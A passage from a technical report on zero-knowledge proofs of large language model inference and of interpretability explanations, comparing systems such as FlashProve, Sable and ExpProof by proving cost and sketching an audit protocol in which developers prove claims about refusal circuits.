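If a computation's size S grows a thousandfold, from a trillion operations to a quadrillion, log₂ S increases from about 40 to 50. Rerunning the model then takes a thousand times as much work as before, while a verifier whose time grows with log S does 25% more work and one whose time grows with log² S does 56% more.

However, the prover's work exceeds the original computation by a large constant factor. Xia and colleagues explain that AI chips are designed for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value in the computation and commit to much of this data. For the billion-weight network of Cong and colleagues, proving took 2,091 seconds, about 590 times as long as the 3.53 seconds for the computation alone. More than half of the proving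 time went into the proof of proof and its hashes, partly because the code ran those steps without parallel processing. Committing to the weights and the structure took another 2,024 seconds, but the developer has to do this only once per model.

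## What do proofs about large language models cost in 2026?

Every check on an explanation consists of runs of the model, so to prove anything about an explanation, a developer must first be able to prove that a committed model gave a certain output on a certain prompt. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that such proofs have historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than the run itself. It also describes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois on how several groups had been narrowing this gap over the previous two years. In self-reported measurements, two systems had brought the gap below a factor of 100 by November 2026 for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

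### From GPT-2 to 400 billion parameters

In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove a run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes, according to Solberg. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) dealt with much smaller models, and Solberg puts its proving time for GPT-2 at about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

A later system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, or 51 seconds per token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) takes that figure from a technical report by Anthropic, which built a competing system.

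Attestable, a company that launched in August with $20 million of funding, claims between 53 and 77 tokens per second on a different model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks alpha results, measured on a single H100 (a data-centre GPU). Attestable hasn't published its code, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

### FlashProve

Anthropic released its own system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it mainly as protection for customers, who can't tell whether a routing service has swapped in a cheaper model or an attacker has altered the text. Auditors similarly worry that the model they test isn't the one the public gets.

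The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model. It sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, so a token uses only about 16 or 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters. FlashProve replaces the model with an integer version, commits to the weights, and then proves requests of up to 1,024 tokens in batches of 24. The proofs are zero-knowledge with respect to the weights, but they don't hide the architecture.

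Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that committing to the model's weights takes about 39 minutes, and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. With one H100 and 24 processor cores, the prover handles about 110 tokens per second. A customer downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once, then an 18.78 MB proof for each request. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

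The 17 seconds is most likely the time per request. The prover works in batches, so the figure could in principle cover 24 requests, but Help Net Security, Infobae and Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, all give it as the time for one proof, and each request has its own proof. The extra threads hardly help, so an auditor with many proofs to check would do better to give each thread its own proof, if there is enough memory.

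At 110 tokens per second, a full request takes 9.3 seconds of GPU time. But a batch of 24 takes almost four minutes, so a customer who wants a proof with each answer would wait much longer for the proof than for the answer.

Anthropic compared this with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, running Llama 4 Maverick on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time per token on average and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. The baseline was prompt processing, which is very efficient because a GPU handles many tokens at once. Writing a reply one token at a time usually takes more GPU time per token, so the ratio could be smaller for a real conversation.

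An auditor also has to trust the program that checks the proofs. FlashProve has two such programs. One is slow and written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Anthropic's team proved in Lean that it accepts only the statements that the soundness theorem covers. The other is the fast C++ program that produced the 17-second figure. It gave the same result as the Lean verifier on every test proof, but nobody has proved that it always will. Someone also has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they describe the intended protocol.

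### Sable

Solberg's Sable, also from November 2026, proves runs of three open Qwen models with roughly 30 billion parameters each. On one recent workstation GPU, it took 92.5 seconds to prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens for Qwen2.5-32B and 121.8 seconds for Qwen3-32B. Solberg estimates that the Qwen2.5-32B proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM.

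The third model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. It does about a tenth of the arithmetic that Qwen3-32B does, but its proof took 84.7 seconds, more than two-thirds as long. Proving time therefore isn't simply proportional to the number of active parameters.

Generating a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same tokens. FlashProve's ratio is 72 to 94, but the two aren't directly comparable because Solberg measured Sable against his own serving program for the integer model, while Anthropic measured FlashProve against a highly optimized commercial-grade setup.

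Sable's proofs are large, at 106 to 477 MiB (a MiB is about 5% more than a MB), and checking one takes 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core. They are not zero-knowledge, which makes the prover's task easier.

| System | Model and parameters | Tokens | Prover's time | Proof size | Verifier's time | Zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Up to 13 billion | One run | Under 15 minutes | Short | — | Yes |
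| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,000 | 14.3 hours | — | — | — |
| Attestable (own figures) | Another model | Window of 16,000 | 53–77 tokens per second | — | — | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (16 billion active) | 1,024 | 9.3 s, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | 21 s on one thread | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s on one core | No |

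### Does the verifier's time grow with the model?

Checking a proof takes 21 seconds for FlashProve and 19 for Sable, although FlashProve's model has more than twelve times as many parameters. This comparison suggests but does not establish that the verifier's time hardly depends on N.

Which system seems to scale better depends on whether we count parameters or arithmetic operations. Assuming two operations per active parameter per token, FlashProve's request takes about 3.3 × 10¹³ operations and Sable's about 2.6 × 10¹⁴. Sable's verifier therefore checks about eight times as much computation in slightly less time.

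In theory, model size should barely affect verification time. If a verifier's time grows with log² S, where S is the number of operations, then eight times as many operations add only about 14%. The two systems differ in ways that could easily hide an effect that small. Only one provides zero knowledge, they use different hash functions and number systems, and they ran on different processors. Sable's own verification times vary by a factor of three across models of nearly the same size, so something other than size must account for that variation.

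A fair test would run one system on several models from the same family, with the same context length and processor. The closest experiment so far is by Cong and colleagues, but their network had no attention. The results for language models are consistent with verification time that grows very slowly with N, but they don't establish the growth rate. They do show that verification takes far less work than running the model on the verifier's own processor.

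### What an audit would cost

The auditor of the refusal explanation needed 6,623 prompts to estimate its average error to within two percentage points. At 1,024 tokens each, FlashProve would take about 17 hours on one H100 to prove the model's outputs on all of them, which would cost around $50 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. An overhead of 70 to 95 times is a trivial expense for an audit, though it would be far too expensive for all of a company's traffic.

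Checking the proofs on one thread would take the auditor about 39 hours, longer than making them. With 24 threads checking separate proofs, it might take under two hours. The proofs would total 124 GB, more than half the size of the model's weights at 4 bits each. Recursion could reduce them to a single short proof, but the figures reported for FlashProve are for separate proofs.

The main benefit of these proofs in 2026 is that an auditor can check them without the weights or a GPU. They don't save time over rerunning the model on good hardware, because an auditor with the weights and suitable GPUs could rerun a request with about a tenth of a second of GPU time. On one processor core, at an assumed 10¹¹ operations per second, the rerun would take about five and a half minutes, about 16 times as long as checking the proof.

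The $50 covers only the model's outputs, and a claim about a circuit needs extra runs. If FlashProve could prove ablated runs at the same speed, which its developers haven't shown, proving a test that ablates everything outside the circuit would take about two days on one GPU, at three runs per prompt. Proving a separate ablation for each edge would take 50 days for 68 edges and 62 years for 32,000. A developer could divide this work among many GPUs, but the proof would still multiply the computation needed for any check by roughly the same factor. An auditor who asks for proof that the whole search ran correctly is therefore asking for far more computation than one who asks for a test of a finished circuit.

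### The proved model and the served model

Both systems prove facts about an integer version of the model, while customers normally get answers from a floating-point version. Solberg reports how often the two versions' most likely next tokens differ on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For FlashProve, they differ at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, they differ at 13.7% of positions, and the integer model's perplexity is 8.3% higher. He attributes about a third of Sable's gap to 8-bit numbers in attention.

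If two versions of a model disagree at 6.8% of positions, and we treat the positions as independent, they will agree on every token of a 100-token reply less than once in a thousand times. Ticong reports a result for FlashProve that is consistent with this estimate. None of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest developer who served the floating-point model would therefore fail a strict check, so failing it wouldn't be evidence of a swap.

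The integer models aren't much worse at answering questions. For both Qwen3 models, Sable's version scores within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Many of the differences on WikiText-2 probably occur where two next words are about equally likely. Refusing the bleach prompt may be much more likely than answering it, in which case both versions would refuse.

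But an MMLU score provides little information about a model's circuits. Two versions could give the same answers while an internal feature responds more weakly in one of them, or drops below the level at which it counts as active. A claimed error of 5% leaves little room for such differences. The developer could avoid the problem by serving the integer model to everyone and finding the explanation in that model too. Solberg argues that exact proofs require serving the integer model anyway. The developer would have to accept the loss of accuracy and retest any explanation found earlier in the floating-point model.

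### Which tokens the proof covers

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the text in the window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, and Ticong reports that this made no measurable difference to speed. This setting uses a looser standard than "the most likely token", so it gives weaker assurance about each token.

Neither setting checks random sampling, although chatbots normally choose among likely tokens at random. A developer could also cut a reply short and still have a valid proof for the shorter reply. Sable checks every generated token and the rule for stopping. It can also check sampling, because the random choices come from a seed that depends on a number the customer supplies.

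For an explanation of refusal, proving one token might be enough if the model's first word settles whether it refuses. But the auditor usually wants to check a claim about a probability, such as the probability of refusal, and a proof of the most likely token shows only that no other token scored higher. The prover would have to include the scores themselves in the statement being proved, which shouldn't add much work because the prover already has to account for them.

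### Longer conversations

FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens is enough for the bleach prompt but not for a long conversation or an agent's record of a day's work. Attestable gives a limit of 16,000 tokens, which it describes as temporary. Solberg tested Sable on up to 16,384 tokens.

Longer contexts cost more per token because attention compares every token with all the earlier ones. Sable proved four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens in 253 seconds, but a single sequence of 16,384 tokens, the same total, took 398. We can use these two times to separate the part of the cost that grows with length from the part that grows with its square. Let a be the first part and b the second, both for 16,384 tokens. Splitting the text into four divides the total attention cost by four, so

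a + b/4 = 253 and a + b = 398.

This gives b = 193 and a = 205, which agrees with Solberg's statement that attention is about half the work at this length. For a context eight times as long, 131,072 tokens, the formula 8a + 64b predicts about 14,000 seconds, or almost four hours. Attention would account for nearly 90% of that time. This assumes the same method still fits in memory, and a better way of proving attention could change the estimate.

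### How many proofs before the weights leak?

FlashProve's commitment hides the weights for a limited number of proofs, after which the developer has to commit again. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches of 24 requests each, or about 16.5 million requests, which matches the figure of 16 million in the press reports. One GPU would need almost five years to use up a commitment, but a thousand GPUs working continuously would do it in two days.

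Checking 32,000 edges on 6,623 prompts would take about 212 million runs, and therefore 13 commitments. A new commitment takes only 39 minutes to make, but the auditor would also need evidence that it contains the same weights as the old one. Otherwise the developer could change models with each new commitment.

For a closed model, Sable is limited to about 20,000 proofs, after which the weights would leak. The auditor's 6,623 prompts would use about a third of that limit, and a test with three runs per prompt would use nearly all of it. Sable in its current form could therefore support only about one simple check of a circuit in a closed model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Open models have no such limit, and anyone with the published weights can recompute Sable's commitment.

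Zero-knowledge proofs can also leak information through the way a service delivers them. Infobae notes Anthropic's warning that the time it takes to generate a FlashProve proof could reveal something about the weights, a risk this version doesn't address. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) explains that when an honest service can't produce a proof because the integer and floating-point models disagree, the failure reveals something about the hidden activations. Song shows that an attacker can learn from such failures after enough requests, however rare they are.

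### Proving the served model directly

With FlashProve-Next, Song, an independent researcher, wants to prove answers from the floating-point model that customers use. The server runs normally and records the values that pass between blocks of the computation. The prover then commits to this record and proves only a random selection of blocks. In each selected block, the recorded output must match the correct one to within a limit on rounding error. Every check starts from the recorded input, so rounding errors can't build up from layer to layer as they did in the bounds for compact proofs.

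In tests on five models, none of about 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic from honest runs failed this check. Song's weight commitment also doesn't degrade with repeated use. If other researchers confirm these results, the scheme would remove two of FlashProve's main limitations.

The scheme gives a weaker guarantee in return. By default, it guarantees catching a provider only if at least half of the computation, weighted by cost, is wrong, or if at least half of the tokens break the sampling rule. This takes three groups of 105 samples, or 315 in total. A provider that gets half the computation wrong has a 2⁻¹⁰⁵ chance of escaping 105 samples, and even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of escaping at least once is only about one in two trillion. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and makes the proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

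Half is a reasonable threshold for a customer who worries that a cheaper model has been swapped in, since a swap makes every block wrong. It is much less suitable for an auditor of explanations, because a refusal may depend on a few components. If a developer falsified one of 10,000 blocks that require equal computation, so that the output on a test prompt matched the explanation's prediction, a random selection of 315 blocks would miss it about 97% of the time.

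The scheme is also far from ready for a large model. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song reports that a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B took 1.49 seconds to prove and 0.02 seconds to verify, but it covered only one of the scheme's checks and made the weights involved public.

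## Which explanations have been proved cryptographically?

FlashProve and Sable prove a model's answers. The main example for explanations, *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), is older and much smaller. It proved that a bank had correctly run LIME, a popular method for explaining single decisions, on a model the bank kept secret. The paper describes itself as the first work to prove explanations.

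In their example, the bank's model turns down a loan application and the applicant asks why. The bank would rather give a reason that the applicant can't contest than one that might support a discrimination claim. Without a proof, the bank could use one model for decisions and another for explanations, choose LIME settings that make a biased decision look harmless, or invent the explanation without running LIME.

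### How LIME explains a decision

LIME approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple weighted sum. For an applicant x and a model f, it works as follows:

1. Draw n invented applicants z₁, …, zₙ by adding random noise to x.
2. Run f on each of them.
3. Give each a weight πᵢ = exp(−‖x − zᵢ‖² / σ²), so that those most like x count most.
4. Find the coefficients w that minimize Σ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + ‖w‖₁.
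5. Report the K coefficients that are largest in absolute value.

The last term in step 4 adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, which pushes the unimportant ones to zero. If f is 1 for approval and the largest coefficients are −0.9 for debt and 0.6 for income, debt has the strongest influence near this applicant. With K = 5, the explanation is five features and five numbers, however large the model is.

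### The commitment and the query

Before anyone applies, the bank publishes a commitment to its weights and another to a secret random number, r_p. The architecture is public, and the bank can either publish the settings for LIME or commit to them.

Each applicant then sends x and their own random number, r_v. The bank uses r_p + r_v as the key to Poseidon, a hash function designed for use inside proofs, and the hashes determine the noise in step 1. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a proof.

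The applicant's number, r_v, matters because LIME can give different results for different random samples. If the bank controlled the randomness, it could run LIME many times in private and publish a run that left out the applicant's postcode. Because the bank must fix r_p before the applicant chooses r_v, it gets only one sample. The applicant can't predict the sample either, because r_p stays secret. A regulator who is shown a stored proof would still need evidence that r_v came from the applicant, since a bank that chose r_v itself could try different values until it got the explanation it wanted.

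The proof covers the hashes, the model's output on x and on every invented applicant, the weights from step 3 (which come from a lookup table), the fit, and the choice of the top K. Together these establish the procedure claim. The commitment also ties the explanation to the model that made the decision.

### Checking the fit without repeating it

Programs usually solve the problem in step 4 by improving a guess many times, and a direct proof would have to cover every improvement. The proof also works in whole numbers, which usually can't represent the exact solution. So in *ExpProof* the bank finds the coefficients outside the proof and proves only that they are close to the best possible.

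A one-feature example shows how. Suppose the quantity to minimize is

½(w − 3)² + |w|.

For any v from −1 to 1, this quantity can never fall below −½v² − 3v. The bank supplies v = −1, which gives a lower limit of 2.5. If it also submits w = 2, the quantity is ½ + 2 = 2.5, so no other w can make it smaller. A rounded answer of w = 2.1 gives 2.505. The difference from the lower limit, 0.005, is called the duality gap, and the verifier accepts the answer if the agreed tolerance is, say, 0.01. If the bank claimed that the feature didn't matter (w = 0), the quantity would be 4.5, and no permitted v would bring the gap below 2.

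With 300 samples and 23 features, the same check takes roughly 14,000 multiplications, most of them to multiply the table of samples by two columns. However, the gap directly limits only the error in the minimized quantity, and it limits the error in each coefficient indirectly. If two coefficients are nearly equal, a loose tolerance could let the bank choose which one to list.

### What ExpProof costs

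Yadav and colleagues used three standard datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 features per person. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units, or 500 to 700 weights, and their random forests had five or six decision trees. Each explanation used 300 samples and listed five features, and they averaged the results over 50 people. Converting the networks to whole numbers lowered accuracy by about 1%.

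For neural networks with standard LIME, proving took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server, checking took at most 0.12 seconds, and proofs were at most about 13 KB. The table gives averages for the recommended variant, together with BorderLIME, an extension of LIME.

| Method and model | Prover's time | Verifier's time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, neural network | 1.17 min | 0.11 s | 10.4 KB |
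| BorderLIME, neural network | 4.85 min | 0.30 s | 18.3 KB |
| LIME, random forest | 2.02 min | 0.14 s | 16.2 KB |
| BorderLIME, random forest | 8.46 min | 0.44 s | 17.3 KB |

They tried four variants of LIME, using uniform or normal noise, with or without the weights in step 3. For each variant, they measured how often the fitted formula and the model made the same prediction on 1,000 fresh points near the applicant. The differences were mostly within the error bars, though normal noise did slightly better on the dataset with the most features. Normal noise slows the proof because it takes an extra lookup, and the weights slow it too. They favour normal noise without weights, since dropping the weights hardly affects the agreement.

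BorderLIME is meant for applicants far from the line between approval and refusal. The model may refuse every invented applicant near such a person, so LIME has no change in the decision to explain. BorderLIME first searches outwards from x in several directions until the decision changes, then runs LIME at the nearest point where it changes. Its explanations agreed with the model at least as well as standard LIME's, but proving them took about four times as long because the proof has to cover the search.

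The prover's work has three parts. Let R be the cost of proving one run of the model, d the number of features, and s the cost of drawing and fitting one sampled value. Then the total is roughly

(n + 1) · R + n · d · s + the cost of sorting d coefficients.

Only R depends on the size of the model. The length of the explanation, K, affects just the last step and what the customer has to read. With 23 features, the 301 runs take nearly 200,000 multiplications, compared with 14,000 for checking the fit, so the model accounts for most of the arithmetic even when it has fewer than 700 weights. Hashing and lookups take extra computation.

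The measured times don't show how time grows with the size of the model. In this proof system, the number of rows in the computation is a power of two, and every standard LIME experiment used 2¹⁸ rows. A lookup table with 200,000 entries already requires that many, whatever the size of the network. This would explain why the three datasets took about the same time.

For text, LIME usually deletes words instead of adding noise. As a rough estimate, proving 301 runs of 1,024 tokens on Llama 4 Maverick at FlashProve's speed would take about 47 minutes on one GPU, and checking the fit would add very little time. A proved attribution for the bleach prompt therefore looks practical, but nobody seems to have built one.

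A customer can check an *ExpProof* proof without other customers' explanations, whereas Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditors had to pool explanations from many people. But those auditors were testing whether explanations matched the model, which *ExpProof* doesn't prove. The agreement on 1,000 points comes from an experiment outside the proof. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof would still be valid if a bank trained a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations.

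### Proving a score on a set of inputs

Proving that an explanation matches a model takes a proof about an average over many inputs. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) built this kind of proof for benchmark scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer proves each of the model's outputs f(xᵢ), and every proof includes the same hash of the weights. A further proof can then establish the average of |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|, where yᵢ is the correct answer. Replacing yᵢ with the explanation's prediction E(xᵢ) turns this average into the error in a sampled faithfulness claim.

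The developer can publish all the individual proofs or only the one for the average. Publishing them all lets an auditor look for groups of inputs on which the explanation fails, but it also reveals outputs that a competitor could use to train a copy of the model. Publishing only the proof for the average hides those outputs, but it also hides any failure confined to one group.

| Model | Parameters | Operations per run | Prover's time | Verifier's time |
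|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network for recognizing digits | 3,600 | 3,500 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s |
| Image decoder | 1.07 million | 12.6 million | 142 s | 0.42 s |
| nanoGPT (small language model) | 250,000 | 51.4 million | 2,781 s | 2.69 s |

The proof for the language model took about 20 times as long as the one for the decoder, partly because the language model does four times as many operations, although it has a quarter as many parameters. It also needed a 219 GB proving key, a file of precomputed data for the prover. Each proof took 2,781 seconds, so proofs for 6,623 prompts would have taken seven months, even with only one token per prompt. FlashProve would need 17 hours for a model more than a million times as large.

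The image decoder is the second half of a network that compresses pictures of faces into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the pictures from those numbers. South and colleagues skipped the first half and proved what the decoder produces from chosen values of the numbers. An ablation similarly sets some of a model's internal values and runs the rest of the model from there, so proofs can in principle cover ablations too.

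### Proving any function of the weights

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general system, ZkAudit. The developer commits to the training data and the weights, and proves that the weights came from training on that data. An auditor then sends a function F, and the developer publishes the value of F(data, weights) with a proof that it is correct. F can be any computable function, so in principle it could run ACDC with chosen settings and return the circuit.

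Their actual audits are simpler. One estimated how highly a film recommender ranked a particular film, to detect whether the provider was secretly suppressing it. Estimating the film's position to within five percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while getting within one point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. Those sample sizes match Hoeffding's formula with a 10% chance of failure, but the errors were much smaller than the targets, at 1.1 and 0.1 points. Another audit, which cost $108, compared features extracted from each of 1,020 training images with those of a copyright holder's image. The most expensive audit cost $8,456 and retrained the recommender under changed conditions to see what difference they made.

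ZkAudit also proves backward passes, because training needs them. Saliency maps and attribution patching use the same kind of calculation. A saliency map scores each part of an input by the slope of the output with respect to that part. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues didn't prove either type of explanation, but they showed that a proof can include the slopes. Their largest image classifier was a version of MobileNet v2 with about 3.5 million parameters.

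Higher precision made proving much slower. Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 seconds with numbers in units of 1/2¹², and the time nearly doubled each time the unit was halved, reaching 328 seconds at 1/2¹⁵. Verification took about 10 milliseconds at every precision. An explanation that depends on small effects, such as the contribution of one edge among thousands, would probably need high precision.

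### Letting the auditor choose the test after the commitment

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use the order of the steps to stop a developer from tuning the model to the test:

1. The auditor chooses a score, such as the model's average loss, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The developer fixes the computation for that score and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
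4. The developer runs the model, commits to the activations after every layer, and proves the score.
5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if the score falls within the range.

The system proves how a finished model performs, not that any training took place, although the acronym stands for "proof of training". The computation it needs therefore doesn't depend on how long training lasted. The auditor can choose to score refusals by the probability the model gives to refusing a set of harmful requests. Auditing an explanation would also require the developer to commit to it in step 2.

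Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds on one A100, an older data-centre GPU, for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and texts of 512 tokens. At 13 billion parameters, proving takes 131 seconds. Verification takes less than half a second at every size. These figures are less reliable than those for FlashProve or Sable because they are sums of separate measurements for each type of operation, made on synthetic numbers with the dimensions of real models. Some are interpolated. A complete proof for a real model could take longer.

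With that caveat, proving time grew only 8.3-fold between the smallest and largest models, while the number of parameters grew 104-fold. The likely reason is softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions. It takes more than half the proving time in the billion-parameter models, and that time depends on the length of the text and the number of attention heads, which grow more slowly than the number of parameters. The time to commit to the weights grows roughly in proportion to their number, at about two minutes per billion parameters.

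### Shapley values

SHAP, another popular attribution method, uses Shapley values from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. Computing these values exactly for a neural network is usually infeasible, so most programs estimate them. *Verified SHAP* (2026) uses neural network verification, the approach that Katz and colleagues applied to aircraft, to calculate exact SHAP values or guaranteed bounds on them. It handles search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods, but it doesn't produce a proof that someone without the weights could check.

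*ZK-Value* (2026) gives zero-knowledge proofs of Shapley values, but for training examples instead of input features. Its scores measure how much each example is worth to whoever is using the data. The method sorts examples into buckets with a special hash function, and a score depends only on how many examples share a bucket. The prover can therefore commit to the counts instead of a separate entry for every pair of training and validation examples in every hash table. This saving is a good reason to choose explanation methods with proofs in mind, as *ExpProof* also did with its variants of LIME.

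### Has anyone proved a circuit?

Searches of preprints and the wider web found no cryptographic proof that a circuit, a sparse autoencoder feature or a probe (a small classifier that reads information from a model's activations) is faithful to a committed large language model. One scheme commits to records of sparse autoencoder features but relies on statistical checks.

Features and probes look easier to prove. The prover could use the commitments that link the layers in *NanoZK* to show that a feature's encoder weights, applied to the hidden activations, give the claimed value. For 50 features in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, this would add about 205,000 multiplications per token, compared with around eight billion for running the model. But if an autoencoder keeps only the most active features, the proof would have to cover the whole dictionary to show which features those were.

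One test of a circuit ablates everything outside it at once. To prove the result, the developer would have to commit to the weights and to a list of the circuit's components before the auditor draws any prompts. The developer would then prove the test's three runs for each prompt, with commitments to the activations on the corrupted prompt, and finally the average difference between the ordinary and ablated outputs. Existing systems already cover every run except the ablated one, which adds a check that two committed values are equal, a basic operation in these proof systems. At FlashProve's speed the whole test would take only about two days, not counting the extra commitments, so the main obstacle seems to be building such a system rather than running it.

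| Work | Claim proved | Kind of claim | Largest model | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | LIME returned this explanation | Procedure | Neural network with under 700 weights | 0.11 s (0.30 s for BorderLIME) |
| South and colleagues | The model reaches this score on public data | Not about an explanation; same form as sampled faithfulness | Image decoder, 1.07 million parameters | 0.42 s per input |
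| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | The auditor's function returned this value | Not about an explanation; could express a procedure claim | MobileNet v2, about 3.5 million parameters | About 0.01 s per proof |
| Liang and colleagues | The committed model reaches this score on texts chosen afterwards | Not about an explanation; same form as sampled faithfulness | 13 billion parameters, from separate measurements of each operation | Under 0.5 s |
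| None found | A circuit is faithful to a committed large language model | Sampled faithfulness or worst-case | — | — |

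## Can the verifier's time be proportional to the explanation?

Proving a test of a circuit would take the developer days of GPU time. The auditor wants a check whose cost depends on the explanation and hardly at all on the model. We can call verification explanation-proportional if

verifier's time ≤ a · |E| + b · log N,

where a and b depend on the level of security but not on the explanation or the model. Many hash-based systems have log² N in place of log N and so meet a slightly looser version of this goal.

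Searches of preprints and the wider web found no published scheme with this goal. The closest is by Liang and colleagues, and it stops a developer from swapping the weights, changing the declared score or claiming a value that the committed weights don't reach on the auditor's texts. According to Infobae, Anthropic also lists proving that a safety analysis used a particular model among FlashProve's possible uses. The protocol below is this report's own combination of published parts. Nobody seems to have built it, so its computing requirements are estimates.

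### Reading the explanation, running it and checking the proof

The auditor's work has three parts, which grow differently. Take again the refusal explanation with 50 features, or about 205,000 numbers.

A computer can read these numbers in about a millisecond. A person needs much longer to understand what the features mean, and no proof shortens that time.

Running the explanation on the whole sample takes about 1.4 trillion multiplications, or about half a minute on one processor core. The time to run E grows with |E| times the size of the sample, so an auditor who runs it on every prompt doesn't meet the goal of time proportional to the explanation. In this case the auditor can't run E, because its inputs are activations that only the developer sees. The developer has to run it inside the proof, and the auditor only has to read E and check the proof.

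The developer's help is essential here. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* considers explanations that must take inputs, produce outputs and be checkable without the original model. Such an explanation includes any decoders, corrections and certificates needed to do this. The paper proves that an exact explanation of this kind can be turned into a program that reproduces the recorded behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest such program.

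A check that takes time proportional to |E| is of little use if the only accurate explanation is enormous. For example, if a model's 6,623 decisions to refuse or comply followed no pattern, the package would need about 6,623 bits. By a standard result in information theory, allowing errors on 5% of the prompts would save only about 29% of that. The refusal explanation avoids this limit because it relies on activations from the model.

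### A protocol for the sampled claim

1. The developer commits to the weights of an integer version of the model. It also publishes the explanation, the behaviour M(x) it predicts, the rule for computing E(x), a pool of prompts and the number of prompts to test.
2. The auditor then draws a random 32-byte seed. A public hash function turns the seed into positions in the pool, which determine the test prompts.
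3. The developer runs the committed model on each prompt and proves the value of M(x). For a claim about a circuit, it also proves the run on the corrupted prompt and the run with everything outside the circuit ablated.
4. Inside the same proof, the developer computes E(x) and the error |M(x) − E(x)|. For a circuit, E(x) is the result of the ablated run.
5. The developer merges all the proofs into one. The final proof establishes that these weights, this explanation and the prompts from this seed give a certain average error.
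6. The auditor hashes the published explanation, checks the proof and compares the average with the threshold, which is 3% in the invented example.

| Step | Developer's work | Auditor's work |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | Order N, once | Download the commitment |
| Publish the explanation | Order of its length | Order of its length |
| Draw the seed | None | 32 bytes |
| Prove the model's runs | 70 to 95 times the runs themselves | None |
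| Run the explanation and compare | Its length × the number of test tokens | None |
| Merge the proofs | One proof of a verification for each run | None |
| Check the final proof | None | Logarithmic in the whole computation |

The auditor doesn't have to read the 6.8 million test tokens, because the pool can have its own Merkle tree and the proof can show that each prompt comes from the position the seed selected. Someone still has to inspect the pool beforehand, since a developer could fill it with easy prompts.

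The seed should come from outside. If it were derived from a hash of the commitment, as in the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the developer could change one unimportant weight to get a new set of prompts and try again. A false claim has up to a 1% chance of passing on each set, so a few hundred attempts would probably be enough to get one through. Each attempt takes only about 14 minutes of GPU time, because the developer doesn't have to prove the ones that fail.

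Making this attack impractical without an outside seed takes a much larger sample. If the sampling error has to be as unlikely as a typical cryptographic failure, say 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the sample-size formula gives 87,510 prompts, about 13 times as many. Song's scheme for checking blocks of a computation similarly takes 315 samples when hashes choose them and 153 when an outside seed does, though part of the saving comes from accepting a higher chance of error.

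An outside seed doesn't help if the developer can quietly ask for another after a bad result, so the auditor should publish every seed it issues and its result. A public source of randomness, fixed in advance, would also reassure a regulator reading the proof later that the auditor and developer didn't pick the seed together.

### The price of 6,623 proofs

Proving the model's outputs for the whole sample with FlashProve takes an estimated 17 hours on one H100, assuming batches of 24. According to *Maverick (2026)*, which describes a rival scheme, FlashProve needs 58.8 seconds to prove a single request alone, so the audit would take about 108 hours without batches. Batching suits an audit because nobody is waiting for an individual answer. Help Net Security reports that the prover also needs about 290 GB of system memory.

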